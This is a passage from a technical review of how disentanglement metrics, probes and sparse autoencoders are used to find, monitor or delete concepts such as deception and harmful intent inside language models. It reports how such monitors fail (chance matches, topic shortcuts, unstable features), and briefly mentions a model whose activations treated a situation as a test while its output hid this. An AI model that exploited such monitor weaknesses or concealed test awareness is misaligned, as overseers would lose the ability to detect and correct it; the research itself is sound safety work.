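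Schwarz made this comparison with 70 pairs, each with one harmful and one legitimate request on the same topic. On broad test sets, probes trained on ordinary harmful and harmless data scored a random harmful request above a random harmless one at least 99.6% of the time. On the matched pairs, this fell to between 70 and 86%. At their original thresholds, the probes for five models caught 94 to 100% of the harmful requests but also blocked 69 to 99% of the legitimate ones. The probes seem to have learned mostly to recognise dangerous topics.

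Training on matched pairs raised the figure to between 98% and 99.5% in the three models tested, so the activations contained the distinction. But a simple classifier that used only the words in the requests reached 95.5% with the same training, and adding activations did not measurably improve it. The pairs evidently differed in wording as well as purpose. When two people send the same words and only one has permission, their requests can't be distinguished from any representation of the text.

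"Separating harmfulness" could therefore mean several things. A developer could represent dangerous topics separately from other topics and delete those that none of the model's users need. Deleting malware this way would also remove knowledge that defenders need. The developer could instead look for a direction that distinguishes harmful from legitimate requests within each topic, an idea similar to conditional independence. A monitor could use this direction if the request or its context reveals the purpose. A third option, closer to what Zhao and colleagues found, is to isolate the model's own judgement that a request is harmful. An operator could read or strengthen that judgement but would have no reason to delete it, since the model would still be able to write malware and would have one less reason to refuse.

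## How separation is measured and why the measures disagree

Developers need a way to check that training has produced the kind of separation they chose. Disentanglement researchers have proposed many scores for this. Between them, the scores measure whether a unit (a single dimension) encodes only one factor, whether a factor occupies only one unit, and whether a probe can recover the factor (informativeness).

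### What each score tests

DCI disentanglement tests whether each unit is exclusive. The experimenter trains a probe to predict every factor from all the units and records how much each unit contributes to each prediction. If Rⱼₖ is the importance of unit j for predicting factor k, and there are K factors, then

Pⱼₖ = Rⱼₖ / (sum of unit j's importance over all K factors)

Dⱼ = 1 + Σₖ Pⱼₖ log_K Pⱼₖ

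DCI disentanglement = Σⱼ ρⱼDⱼ

Dⱼ is 1 if unit j matters for only one factor and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. The weight ρⱼ is the unit's share of the total importance, so a unit that predicts nothing has zero weight.

Modularity tests the same property with mutual information instead of a probe. For each unit, it finds the factor with which the unit has the highest mutual information. It then averages the squares of the unit's mutual information with the other factors, divides that average by the square of the highest value, and subtracts the result from 1. The final score is the unweighted average over the units.

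The BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores test exclusivity less directly. For the BetaVAE score, the experimenter picks a factor at random and draws 64 pairs of images, each pair sharing that factor's value but varying freely in everything else. The average difference within pairs should be zero in any unit that encodes only the shared factor. A linear classifier predicts the shared factor from these averages, and its accuracy is the score. For the FactorVAE score, all the images in a batch share the factor's value. The experimenter divides each unit's variance in the batch by its usual variance, finds the unit that varies least, and predicts the factor from that unit's identity by majority vote.

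The Mutual Information Gap (MIG) tests whether a factor occupies only one unit:

MIG = (1/K) Σₖ [I₁(vₖ) − I₂(vₖ)] / H(vₖ)

I₁(vₖ) and I₂(vₖ) are the largest and second-largest amounts of information that individual units have about factor vₖ. H(vₖ) is the factor's entropy, which is 1 bit for a yes-or-no factor with equally common values. SAP (Separated Attribute Predictability) measures how well each unit alone predicts the factor, then subtracts the second-best result from the best. DCI also has a completeness score, which applies the entropy formula to the importance of all the units for one factor. Its informativeness score is the probe's accuracy.

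### A duplicated concept and a shared unit

Suppose that half of all texts are deceptive, half are about finance, and the two properties are independent. In the first representation, units 1 and 2 both equal 1 for deceptive texts and 0 for honest ones, and unit 3 equals 1 for texts about finance and 0 for all others.

| Unit | Information about deception | Information about finance | Dⱼ |
|---|---|---|---|
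| 1 | 1 bit | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 bit | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 bit | 1 |

For deception, MIG is (1 − 1)/1 = 0, because the second-best unit is as informative as the best. DCI disentanglement is a perfect 1, no matter how the probe divides the importance between the two copies.

In the second representation, unit 1 encodes both concepts. It is 0 for honest texts not about finance, 1 for honest texts about finance, 2 for deceptive texts not about finance and 3 for deceptive texts about finance. Unit 2 is noise.

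| Unit | Information about deception | Information about finance | Dⱼ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | no weight |

MIG is now (1 − 0)/1 = 1 for both concepts. But unit 1 is equally important for both, so D₁ = 1 + ½ log₂ ½ + ½ log₂ ½ = 0, and the overall DCI disentanglement score is also 0.

A monitor would work with either representation. It could read either copy in the first, and put a threshold between 1 and 2 in the second. Informativeness is therefore the score that matters for reading a concept, and a low MIG or DCI disentanglement score may be harmless.

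If a developer tries to delete deception from the first representation by zeroing unit 1, it remains intact in unit 2. A new probe would reveal the mistake, and zeroing both units would correct it without affecting finance. In the second representation, zeroing unit 1 also destroys finance, and no other choice of unit avoids this. A developer who plans to delete a concept should therefore worry most about DCI disentanglement, while completeness shows how many units they must find.

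### How far the scores agree

Locatello and colleagues compared these six metrics across the models in their 2019 study. All except Modularity were strongly correlated on dSprites and two of its variants, but only mildly on the other data sets. BetaVAE and FactorVAE agreed closely, as did MIG and DCI disentanglement, which is surprising given the two tables.

*Measuring Disentanglement* (Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues, 2020) offers a possible explanation for why these scores agree on small VAEs. If a representation has only as many units as factors, and encodes every factor, then giving each unit a single factor also means giving each factor a single unit. These two properties are separate in principle, but the size of the representation links them. A language model has thousands of dimensions, so many units can encode the same factor, and the agreement on small VAEs is a poor guide to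 how the scores would behave there.

Carbonneau and colleagues also found that Modularity gives overly generous scores. It considers only the ratio between a unit's information about its main factor and its information about the others, so a unit that encodes almost nothing can still score well. It also doesn't discount unused units, which are common in VAEs. This may be why it disagreed with the other metrics in 2019.

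To see whether the disagreements matter in practice, the researchers trained β-VAEs with 36 combinations of penalty strength and size on each of two data sets, then ranked the models by each metric. The rankings often agreed only weakly, and some were inversely related. People using different metrics would have chosen different models, even when the metrics were meant to measure the same property.

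They then tested the metrics on artificial representations whose structure they knew. When they spread every factor equally over two units and made every unit encode two factors, the BetaVAE score was still perfect, because its classifier can succeed by recognising which pair of units changes least, even if no unit is exclusive to one factor. MIG was 0 whether a factor had two copies or four, since it uses only the best two units for each factor. DCI completeness distinguished the two cases (0.7 and 0.4) when the probe was a random forest, a collection of decision trees. With a linear probe trained to use few units, completeness was a perfect 1 in both cases, because the probe didn't use the spare copies.

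*How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019) had already found that existing metrics do not reliably give high scores to disentangled representations and low scores to entangled ones. Carbonneau and colleagues, however, considered DCI with a random forest the best metric overall, and advised reporting each property and each factor separately.

### Repairs to DCI, and new problems

*DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022) shows that DCI disentanglement depends heavily on the probe. On photographs of a robot arm, the raw pixels scored 0.84 with a random forest but 0.22 with a neural network. A β-VAE scored 0.39 with the random forest and 0.46 with the neural network. With the random forest, which is the recommended version of the metric, the raw pixels therefore scored as far more disentangled than the output of a method designed to disentangle them. I₁ and I₂ in MIG do not depend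 on a trained probe, but they do depend on how the experimenter divides continuous values into bins.

If an invertible linear map mixes the true factors evenly, DCI disentanglement is 0 in theory, even though a linear probe can recover every factor perfectly. Eastwood and colleagues therefore added a score called explicitness, which measures how easily a probe can use the information. The experimenter trains probes of increasing capacity and plots their error. Explicitness is 1 if the simplest probe already does as well as any other, and 0 if the error falls in a straight line from a baseline to the best possible value as capacity rises. Eastwood and colleagues also report size, the number of factors divided by the number of units, because larger representations tend to be easier to read.

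Explicitness predicted the usefulness of representations better than the older scores did. Across 30 representations and 14 simple prediction tasks, its correlation with linear probe performance was 0.96, while DCI disentanglement and completeness correlated much more weakly. This is encouraging for monitoring, but the tasks only involved reading information from the representations. Even perfect informativeness and explicitness guarantee recovery of the factors only up to an invertible linear map, which can change what an ablation damages.

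Carbonneau and colleagues also note that rotating a perfectly disentangled representation lowers its score on existing metrics. Every factor still has its own direction, but the directions no longer line up with the units. In a language model, concepts usually lie along directions that mix many units, so a low score for individual units is weak evidence that the concepts are not separate. The experimenter has to choose the directions first and then score them.

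Correlated factors can also make a metric misleading. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) studied MCC, the average correlation between factors and their matched units, which was the most common metric in the 62 papers they reviewed. They proved that as the factors become more correlated, MCC approaches 1 even for a representation that mixes them. In their experiments it reached 0.97. If deceptive texts are nearly always persuasive, for example, a unit that mixes the two concepts correlates strongly with both, which raises MCC.

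MCC can also be high for a representation that contains no information about the factors. Pure noise scored 0.83 when there were half as many units as labelled examples and as many factors as units. The matching step searches many units for the best correlation, and with few examples some unit will correlate with any label by chance. In their analysis, the best chance correlation is roughly √(2 ln m / n) for m units and n examples, which is about 0.4 for a model with 4,096 units and 100 labelled texts. Testing the chosen unit on new texts would show that the match was due to chance, and they recommend always reporting the score of a random representation of the same size.

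DCI disentanglement has a similar weakness in large representations. When Joshi, Saulus and colleagues mixed five factors linearly into increasing numbers of units, the score rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 units per factor to 0.80 with ten, although every unit still mixed the factors. Sparse autoencoders often have thousands of features for each labelled concept, so a high score for an autoencoder may be partly due to its size.

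### The need for true factors

All of these scores require the true factors, and BetaVAE and FactorVAE also require images that share one factor while the others vary. These requirements are easy to meet with computer-generated images, but nobody has a complete list of factors for text.

An incomplete list of labelled concepts can hide the damage that a safety team wants to avoid. Suppose the developer labels deception and politeness but not finance, and politeness has a unit to itself. The unit shared by deception and finance now appears important only for deception, so DCI disentanglement rises from 0 to 1. Carbonneau and colleagues consider it a strength if a metric still gives a perfect representation a perfect score when some factors are unmeasured. That is reasonable for comparing training methods, but it means a perfect score covers only the labelled concepts.

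### Changing one attribute and checking the others

For language models, the most common measure is probe accuracy, which corresponds to informativeness and shows only that a concept can be decoded. A stronger test is to change one concept inside the model and observe the effect on the others.

RAVEL, a benchmark from Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, does this with facts about cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. The experimenter gives the model a prompt such as "Paris is in the continent of", and replaces one candidate feature in its activations with the value it has in a text about Tokyo. If the feature encodes the continent, the answer should change from Europe to Asia. The same replacement should leave French as the answer to a prompt about the language that people in Paris speak. The benchmark reports

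Disentangle = ½ (Cause + Iso)

where Cause is how often the target attribute changes as intended, and Iso is how often the other attributes keep their correct values, averaged over those attributes.

Huang and colleagues tested several methods on Llama2-7B, a language model from 2023. The table gives scores on entities left out of the methods' training data.

| Method for finding the feature | Disentangle score |
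|---|---|
| Replace the whole representation | 40.5% |
| Principal component analysis | 39.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6% |
| Adversarial linear probe | 48.8% |
| Subspace trained to change the target | 56.5% |
| Subspace trained to change the target and preserve the rest | 60.1% |

An intervention that did nothing would score about 50%, with a Cause of 0 and an Iso of 1, because the tests generally use facts that the model already gets right. The sparse autoencoder therefore did slightly worse than leaving the model alone, perhaps partly because it reconstructs activations imperfectly, which can change answers unrelated to the chosen feature. Even the best method's 60.1% is only about 10 points above doing nothing, and the separate values of Cause and Iso are more informative than their average.

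The best method succeeded by training on both goals, and used a subspace only about 4% the size of the representation. But it could not separate country from language, or latitude from longitude. None of the five supervised methods could separate these pairs, which suggests that the model itself links the attributes in each pair. Language and continent, however, could be separated.

Some of these side effects are correct. If an intervention makes a model place Paris in Japan, the model should also place it in Asia to stay consistent, but RAVEL counts that second change as a failure of isolation. An intervention on deception may likewise have correct side effects on what the model asserts, so before running such a test, a developer would have to decide which changes count as damage and which follow from the concept.

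### Steering one known concept and measuring four

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, asked whether good disentanglement scores predict clean steering. They used a grammar to generate about 382,000 training sentences, each with a known voice, tense, sentiment and domain. For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, present, positive and scientific. They could also make chosen values, such as positive sentiment and science, occur together more often. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of two small language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and compared them with linear probes.

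The probes had the highest MCC until the correlation between concepts reached about 0.9. The autoencoders scored well on DCI disentanglement, informativeness and explicitness, but poorly on completeness. Most features responded to only one concept, but each concept was spread over several features, and adding features to a probe generally brought little improvement after about ten. This resembles the first worked table, which has duplicates but no sharing. Mueller and colleagues therefore expected that steering a feature might not change its own concept but would have little effect on the others.

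To test this, they took the feature most correlated with each concept value, steered it by setting it to five times its maximum activation in training, and used probes on the final layer to measure the change in every concept. *Selectivity* is the change in the intended value divided by the sum of the changes in other concepts' values. *Independence* compares the change in a value when they steer its own feature with its total change when they steer the features for other concepts. Both are ratios and can exceed 1. The table gives the averages for autoencoders trained with a correlation of 0.1 between science and positive sentiment.

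| Autoencoder | Selectivity, Pythia | Independence, Pythia | Selectivity, Gemma | Independence, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (ReLU) | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Top-K (keeps only the strongest features) | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Sparse shift (trained on differences) | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.50 |

Steering moved the intended concept, but it also moved many others. A selectivity of 0.25 means the side effects add up to four times the intended effect. The sum covers seven to nine values of other concepts, so a typical side effect is about half the size of the intended one. A few features were much more selective than average. Raising the correlation in the training data to 0.9 improved some scores and worsened others.

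One explanation is that the disentanglement scores measure when a feature becomes active, whereas steering depends on how later layers respond to it. When Mueller and colleagues instead chose features by their estimated effect on the output, the steering effects were larger but selectivity was slightly lower.

They also checked whether the features interfere with one another by steering two at once. The change in a concept almost exactly equalled the sum of the changes from steering each feature separately (R² of at least 0.98). This makes the side effects fairly predictable, but two features that do not interact can still affect the same concept. A developer therefore could not establish that deception is separate from honest persuasion by showing that their features do not interact.

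The experiment steered features at five times their maximum activation, and a gentler intervention might have been more selective. The probes measured concepts in the final layer, and a probe can become unreliable when steering pushes activations far from those it was trained on. The sentences were also much simpler than ordinary text, but simple text with perfect labels should have made separation easier, and most of the features still failed the test.

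### What a claim of separation should report

A developer evaluating a monitor should report its accuracy on new texts, preferably including pairs matched by topic, and the result of the same procedure on a random representation. They should also report how strongly the concept correlates with others in the test data. DCI disentanglement and MIG add little for this purpose.

For steering, the report should list the effect on the chosen concept and on each of the other concepts tested, at the strength an operator would use. If an intervention leaves 99 concepts unchanged and ruins one, Iso is 0.99, even if the ruined concept is the model's willingness to report bad news. The effects should be measured in the model's outputs as well as with probes.

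A developer who claims to have deleted a concept also needs to report how well a newly trained probe can still recover it and what the model can no longer do. Mueller and colleagues found concepts spread over about ten features, so removing only the best feature would probably leave the concept readable. The developer should also repeat the procedure over several training runs and publish how much the results vary, because disentanglement can vary greatly with the random seed.

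The strength of this evidence depends on which other concepts the developer tests. The list should include concepts that nobody expects to change. Before seeing the results, the developer should commit to the list and to which changes would count as legitimate. A useful claim might then be that removing ten named features reduces a new linear probe for deception to chance, while performance on each of 200 listed tasks falls by less than 2%. Another team could check that claim and add a task the developer had not thought of.

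## Finding concept directions after training with sparse autoencoders

A developer who did not plan for separation can still look for it in the finished model. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small second network that someone trains on the activations of one layer. It turns an activation h into a much longer code z and then rebuilds h from the code:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

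The function σ sets most entries of z to zero. A ReLU autoencoder zeroes the negative entries, while a TopK autoencoder keeps only the k largest. The rebuilt activation is therefore a constant plus a sum of a few columns of W_dec, each a vector of length 1 multiplied by its feature's strength. The columns form the dictionary, and each is a candidate concept direction. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a dictionary of 73,728 features for a layer of Gemma-2-2B whose activations have 2,304 entries, with 80 to 320 features active at a time.

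The standard loss is

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ |zⱼ|

The last term charges for activity. TopK needs no such term, because it fixes the number of active features directly.

Suppose deception adds (1, 0) to an activation and persuasiveness adds (0, 1). A dictionary with those two vectors reconstructs the activation of a deceptive, unpersuasive text using one feature at strength 1. A dictionary rotated by 45 degrees, with (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), needs both features at strength 0.71, for a total of 1.41. Both reconstructions are perfect, so only sparsity favors the first dictionary. Sparsity is therefore the kind of inductive bias that the impossibility theorem requires.

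The bias works against separation when concepts often occur together. A text that is both deceptive and persuasive has the activation (1, 1), which gives a sparsity penalty of 2 with separate features but 1.41 with a single feature in the direction (0.71, 0.71). An autoencoder with room for a third feature can lower its loss by using it for the combination, and the deception feature then stays off for persuasive lies. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) describes a milder case from earlier work, in which a feature for words starting with L may stay off at "lion" because that word has its own feature.

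### The same data with different seeds

Early results on sensitivity to the random seed were reassuring. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) found training robust across two seeds, and studies of ReLU autoencoders on GPT-2 found that over 90% of features were common to different runs. Paulo and Belrose tested the newer TopK type. They trained two autoencoders with 32,768 features each on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and changing only the initial weights. They then paired features across the two autoencoders to maximise average similarity, and counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

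The two runs shared only 42% of their features. With nine runs, about 35% of a run's features appeared in none of the other eight. Two runs on Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features each, shared 30%. Runs with larger dictionaries shared a smaller fraction of their features, which makes it less likely that scaling up will produce a complete list of concepts.

The threshold is also lenient, since a cosine of 0.7 is an angle of about 45 degrees. Ablating one run's version of a feature could leave 71% of the length of the other run's version.

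Many of the unshared features were easy to interpret. One run had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and the most similar feature in the other run responded to characters inside longer words. So if a developer searches one dictionary for a dangerous concept and doesn't find it, the concept may still be in the model.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give a more detailed and somewhat milder picture. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared in the others. They also used a cosine threshold of 0.7, but compared only decoder vectors. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. The table compares three types of autoencoder at similar sparsity. JumpReLU learns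 a separate activation threshold for each feature, and explained variance is the share of the variation in activations that the autoencoder reproduces.

| Type | Active features | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 0.83 | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.88 | 62% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.89 | 52% | 9.8% |

With more training, the share of unstable features in TopK autoencoders fell to about 8% and then levelled off. Deleting the stable features from the reconstruction harmed GPT-2's predictions far more than deleting four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features tended to respond to word fragments and punctuation.

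A developer could therefore train several autoencoders and keep the features that recur. Gerasimov and colleagues built dictionaries this way and lost almost no explained variance. But unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens, against 0.44% for stable ones. Hazardous knowledge is probably rare too, so this method might discard the features that represent it. As with VAEs, runs that share an architecture may also share the errors it causes.

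The unstable features changed individually from run to run, but together they covered much the same subspace each time. A synthetic test shows how this can happen. It used 100 true features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of them in a single plane. The other 80 reappeared in nearly every run, while those in the plane reappeared about a quarter of the time, because there are many ways to choose axes within a plane. This fits the earlier weekday example, where the plane is meaningful but no single direction in it is. In GPT-2, however, the unstable features filled the equivalent of 59 to 65% of the layer's dimensions. Finding the same subspace every time is less impressive when it is that large, and ablating it would wreck the model.

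### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues asked whether good scores show that an autoencoder has found the right features. They first made synthetic activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave four types of autoencoder the correct dictionary size and sparsity. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three types explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK, which limits active features across a whole batch instead of for each input, recovered 3 of the 3,200.

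With a more realistic spread of frequencies, all four types explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7 to 9%, nearly all of them the most common ones. The features in this test were independent, so correlated concepts would probably make recovery even harder.

Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so the next test compared ordinary autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B with versions that had random parts. In one version, the decoder vectors stayed at their random starting values while the rest of the autoencoder was trained. In the "soft-frozen" version, each vector could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.

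The soft-frozen version nearly matched full training on explained variance (0.79 against 0.85) and on how accurately a language model's descriptions of its features predicted their activity (88% against 90%). It did as well or better on RAVEL, a benchmark for changing one fact about a city while preserving the others.

This soft-frozen baseline is less random than it sounds, because the autoencoder can still learn quite a lot. If the starting directions are uniformly random, the closest of 73,728 vectors to any given concept direction has a cosine with it of about √(2 ln 73,728 / 2,304) = 0.10. Turning that vector as far as the constraint allows raises the cosine to 0.68, almost enough to count as a match in the seed studies.

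The fully frozen decoder is the fairer test, and here training did help. Without it, explained variance was only 0.58, and the RAVEL score was 0.57 to 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 with it. An edit that did nothing would score around 0.5. But when Korznikov and colleagues picked the single best feature for detecting a concept such as sentiment or a person's profession, random and trained directions both reached 70% accuracy, probably because of the kind of chance matches that inflate MCC. They criticize how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders and do not claim that the method is worthless.

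Stability is better than interpretability scores at distinguishing a trained model from an untrained one. Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing. The share of stable features fell sharply, but automatic descriptions of the features could still score well.

### Each architecture finds the geometry it assumes

In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) explicitly connect these problems to the disentanglement literature. They argue that the choice of σ determines where in activation space a feature can be active, and so which concepts it can isolate. A ReLU or JumpReLU feature is active on one side of a flat boundary. If mild, moderate and severe harm lie in that order along one direction, such a feature can isolate "severe" or "moderate and severe", but never "moderate" alone. TopK can separate concepts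 by angle, but using it means assuming that every concept needs the same number of features.

They tested this on clusters of artificial points, each standing for a concept. ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders identified a linearly separable cluster perfectly (an F1 score of 1, meaning no missed points or false alarms), but no feature scored above 0.5 on a cluster that a flat boundary could not isolate. In another test, five clusters had between 6 and 126 dimensions each. TopK reconstructed a cluster well only when k was larger than that cluster's dimension, so some values of k worked for the lower-dimensional clusters but not for the higher-dimensional ones.

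Hindupur and colleagues then built an autoencoder to suit these data. SpaDE activates features according to the distance between an activation and a set of learned reference points, and it can vary the number of active features. It scored 1 on both kinds of cluster, and on the vision model DINOv2 its best features matched image classes more closely than those of the other autoencoders. But SpaDE itself assumes that concepts lie far apart in ordinary distance, and the tests used only concepts that exclude one another, whereas a text can involve both deception and finance. The results therefore support the general point about assumptions better than they support using SpaDE on language models.

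### When sparse features are identifiable

If wrong assumptions cause the instability, better ones might remove it. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) applies statistical identifiability to sparse autoencoders. Identifiability here requires independent runs on unlimited data to produce almost the same dictionary and codes, apart from the order and sign of the features.

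Two training runs of a sparse autoencoder can learn the same dictionary of feature vectors and still disagree about which features are active in a given text. This is a problem for a monitor, which depends on the active features. Suppose the dictionary contains the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.89), and two features can be active at once. An autoencoder can rebuild (1, 1) exactly from the first pair, at strength 1 each, or from the second pair, at strength about 0.75 each.

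Their positive theorem guarantees near-agreement on both the dictionary and the codes under four conditions:

- The reconstruction error is small for essentially every input.
- The vectors of the features active in any two inputs are close to perpendicular.
- Features occur in varied combinations, so that no two always appear together.
- Among inputs with the same active features, the strengths vary enough.

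The remaining disagreement shrinks to zero as the reconstruction error does. While formalising the proofs in the proof checker Lean with help from GPT-6 Astra, Nelson and colleagues found that their original fourth condition was too weak, and they replaced it.

The second condition is a relaxed form of the restricted isometry property, which requires the length of a code to be close to the length of the activation it rebuilds:

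(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

D is the dictionary, and δ is 0 for perpendicular vectors. In the earlier example, the deception and finance vectors have a dot product of 0.6, so δ is 0.6. The classical property must hold for every possible combination of features, which is infeasible to check for a large dictionary. The relaxed form covers only combinations that occur in the data, so it offers no guarantee for text unlike the training data.

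The theorem holds for correlated concepts as long as they sometimes occur separately. As before, though, different training runs can produce the same solution even when it mixes the concepts a developer cares about.

Nelson and colleagues made three cumulative changes to a TopK autoencoder. They allowed features to have negative strengths, so that one feature could represent two opposites, and then added a penalty on overlap between features likely to be active together. They then replaced the one-step encoder with one that refines the code five times. In the table, "dictionary" is the average cosine similarity between matched vectors in two runs, and "codes" is the number of features active in both runs divided by the number active in either. The synthetic data came from 4,096 random concept vectors.

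| Version | Synthetic, dictionary | Synthetic, codes | Pythia-160M, dictionary | Pythia-160M, codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| Negative strengths | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| With overlap penalty | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| With five-step encoder | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

The full method is almost perfect on synthetic data, but on a real language model it is slightly less stable than the TopK autoencoder it was supposed to improve. The simplest change works best there. On DINOv2, the overlap penalty raised agreement between codes from 0.52 to 0.59, but the five-step encoder lowered it to 0.36.

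The five-step version also had the lowest reconstruction error on Pythia, so lower error did not mean more stability there. That doesn't contradict the theorem, because the error was still 0.15 on activations scaled to length 1, which is far from zero. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training gets stuck in different solutions. Stability did not make the features better for deletion either. In a test that removes an unwanted correlation from a classifier by zeroing features, plain TopK scored 0.38 and the three modified versions scored between 0.29 and 0.35.

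### Moving away from complete accounts

Much of this work aimed to break a network into interpretable parts and explain how they produce its behaviour. In December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from that aim, towards work likely to help safety within 6 to 18 months. A complete explanation had proved difficult, but much of the team's reasoning concerned urgency. Newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, and investigators need to find out why models misbehaved in real incidents. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

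Some of Anthropic's newer work translates activations into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model's activations represented the situation as a test but its output did not mention this. Lindsey thinks such tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. They also don't identify a direction or parameters to delete, so they are much better suited to monitoring concepts than to removing them.

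*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition and that most neurons can be understood without a sparse autoencoder. In an updated version of the image model InceptionV1, it finds 99 to 100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret. If this holds for language models, the autoencoder's seed would no longer matter. But a neuron that is easy to interpret can contain only part of a concept, in which case deleting the neuron would not remove the whole concept.

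### Locating a concept or placing it

For the safety proposal, the instability matters most when developers don't know in advance which concepts to look for. A developer who wants to rule out dangerous concepts can't rely on one dictionary, and probably not on ten. The instability matters less for a named concept such as deception, because developers can find a direction for it from labelled texts, without a sparse autoencoder. In the tests of sycophancy and refusal described earlier, a probe trained on labels also identified the concept far more accurately than a sparse autoencoder did. Faults in the labels affect the probe's direction, but the autoencoder's seed doesn't.

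If developers place a concept during training, they don't have to search for it afterward, because they chose its location. But placement doesn't ensure that the location holds the whole concept and nothing else, or that the model uses the copy stored there. These properties could vary between seeds, as sparse features do. Checking whether they vary means training the whole model again, while training another autoencoder for a small model takes a few hours. Placement also requires someone to name the concept before training. A sparse autoencoder revealed the "toxic persona" behind emergent misalignment, and few people would have thought to reserve a place for it.

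Developers could use random baselines to test both approaches. They could assign a location using shuffled labels, or pick a random direction in a finished model, and run the same deletion test on it. If deleting the real location or direction doesn't reduce deception much more than deleting its random counterpart, for the same damage to everything else the model does, then knowing where the concept is located is of little use.

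## Fixing a concept to a chosen direction during training

Sparse Concept Anchoring is the most literal way to fix a concept to a chosen direction. Before training starts, the developer picks a vector, say (1, 0, 0, 0) for red, and adds terms to the loss that pull the network's representation of red onto it. In work that appeared at a workshop in April 2026, Fraser and Wielopolski tested the method on autoencoders that compress a colour into four or five numbers and then rebuild it. Colour is an easy concept to test because anyone can compute how red an input is and see the colour the network produces.

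### Attraction and repulsion

The network first rescales the encoder's output z to length 1:

ẑ = z / ‖z‖

Every colour is now a point on a sphere, so only its direction carries information. Training adds as many as four penalties, each with its own weight, to the reconstruction error. Here v is the chosen direction and d is the dimension it lies along.

| Penalty | Formula | Examples it applies to |
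|---|---|---|
| Separation | average of (ẑᵢ·ẑⱼ)¹⁰⁰ over pairs in a batch | all |
| Attraction to v | 1 − ẑ·v | labelled only |
| Repulsion from dimension d | (ẑ_d)² | all |
| Repulsion from −v | max(0, −ẑ·v) | all |

The separation penalty keeps colours from crowding together. Because of its high exponent, it affects only near-duplicates. The penalty is 0.37 for a pair with a cosine of 0.99, but only 0.00003 at a cosine of 0.9.

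The labels are rare and noisy. Pure red gets the label "red" 8% of the time, and an orange with half as much green as red gets it 0.8% of the time. A typical run had 83 labels in 96,064 examples, or about 0.09%. The task was easier than this rate suggests, because the training set contained only 512 distinct colours. Each colour appeared about 188 times, and pure red received its label about 15 times. Most of a language model's training text is repeated far less often.

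Attraction and repulsion work against each other, since repulsion also applies to red. Let c be the cosine between pure red and v, and let λₐ and λᵣ be the weights on attraction and on repulsion from the dimension. If we take the published loss literally and ignore reconstruction, pure red costs on average

0.08 λₐ(1 − c) + λᵣc²

This is lowest at c = 0.04 λₐ/λᵣ, or at c = 1 if that number exceeds 1. With equal weights, red would end up almost perpendicular to its own anchor, and attraction would need 25 times the weight of repulsion to bring red fully to it. Fraser and Wielopolski avoided this by changing the weights during training. Repulsion starts strong, which clears the dimension. Attraction takes over early on, and repulsion falls almost to zero halfway through. They tuned these schedules by hand while watching the latent space change, and found no fixed weights that worked well.

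### Removing red from a colour network

They trained 60 four-dimensional networks with attraction but no repulsion, and 60 five-dimensional networks with both. They then tried two interventions. Suppression subtracts the part of ẑ that lies along v, if that part is positive. Deletion permanently zeroes the weights into and out of the red dimension. The table shows how much each intervention raised the reconstruction error in the best network of each kind.

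| Network | Intervention | Red | Cyan | Lime, purple, black, grey, white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attraction only | Suppression | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Attraction only | Deletion | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| With repulsion | Suppression | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| With repulsion | Deletion | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

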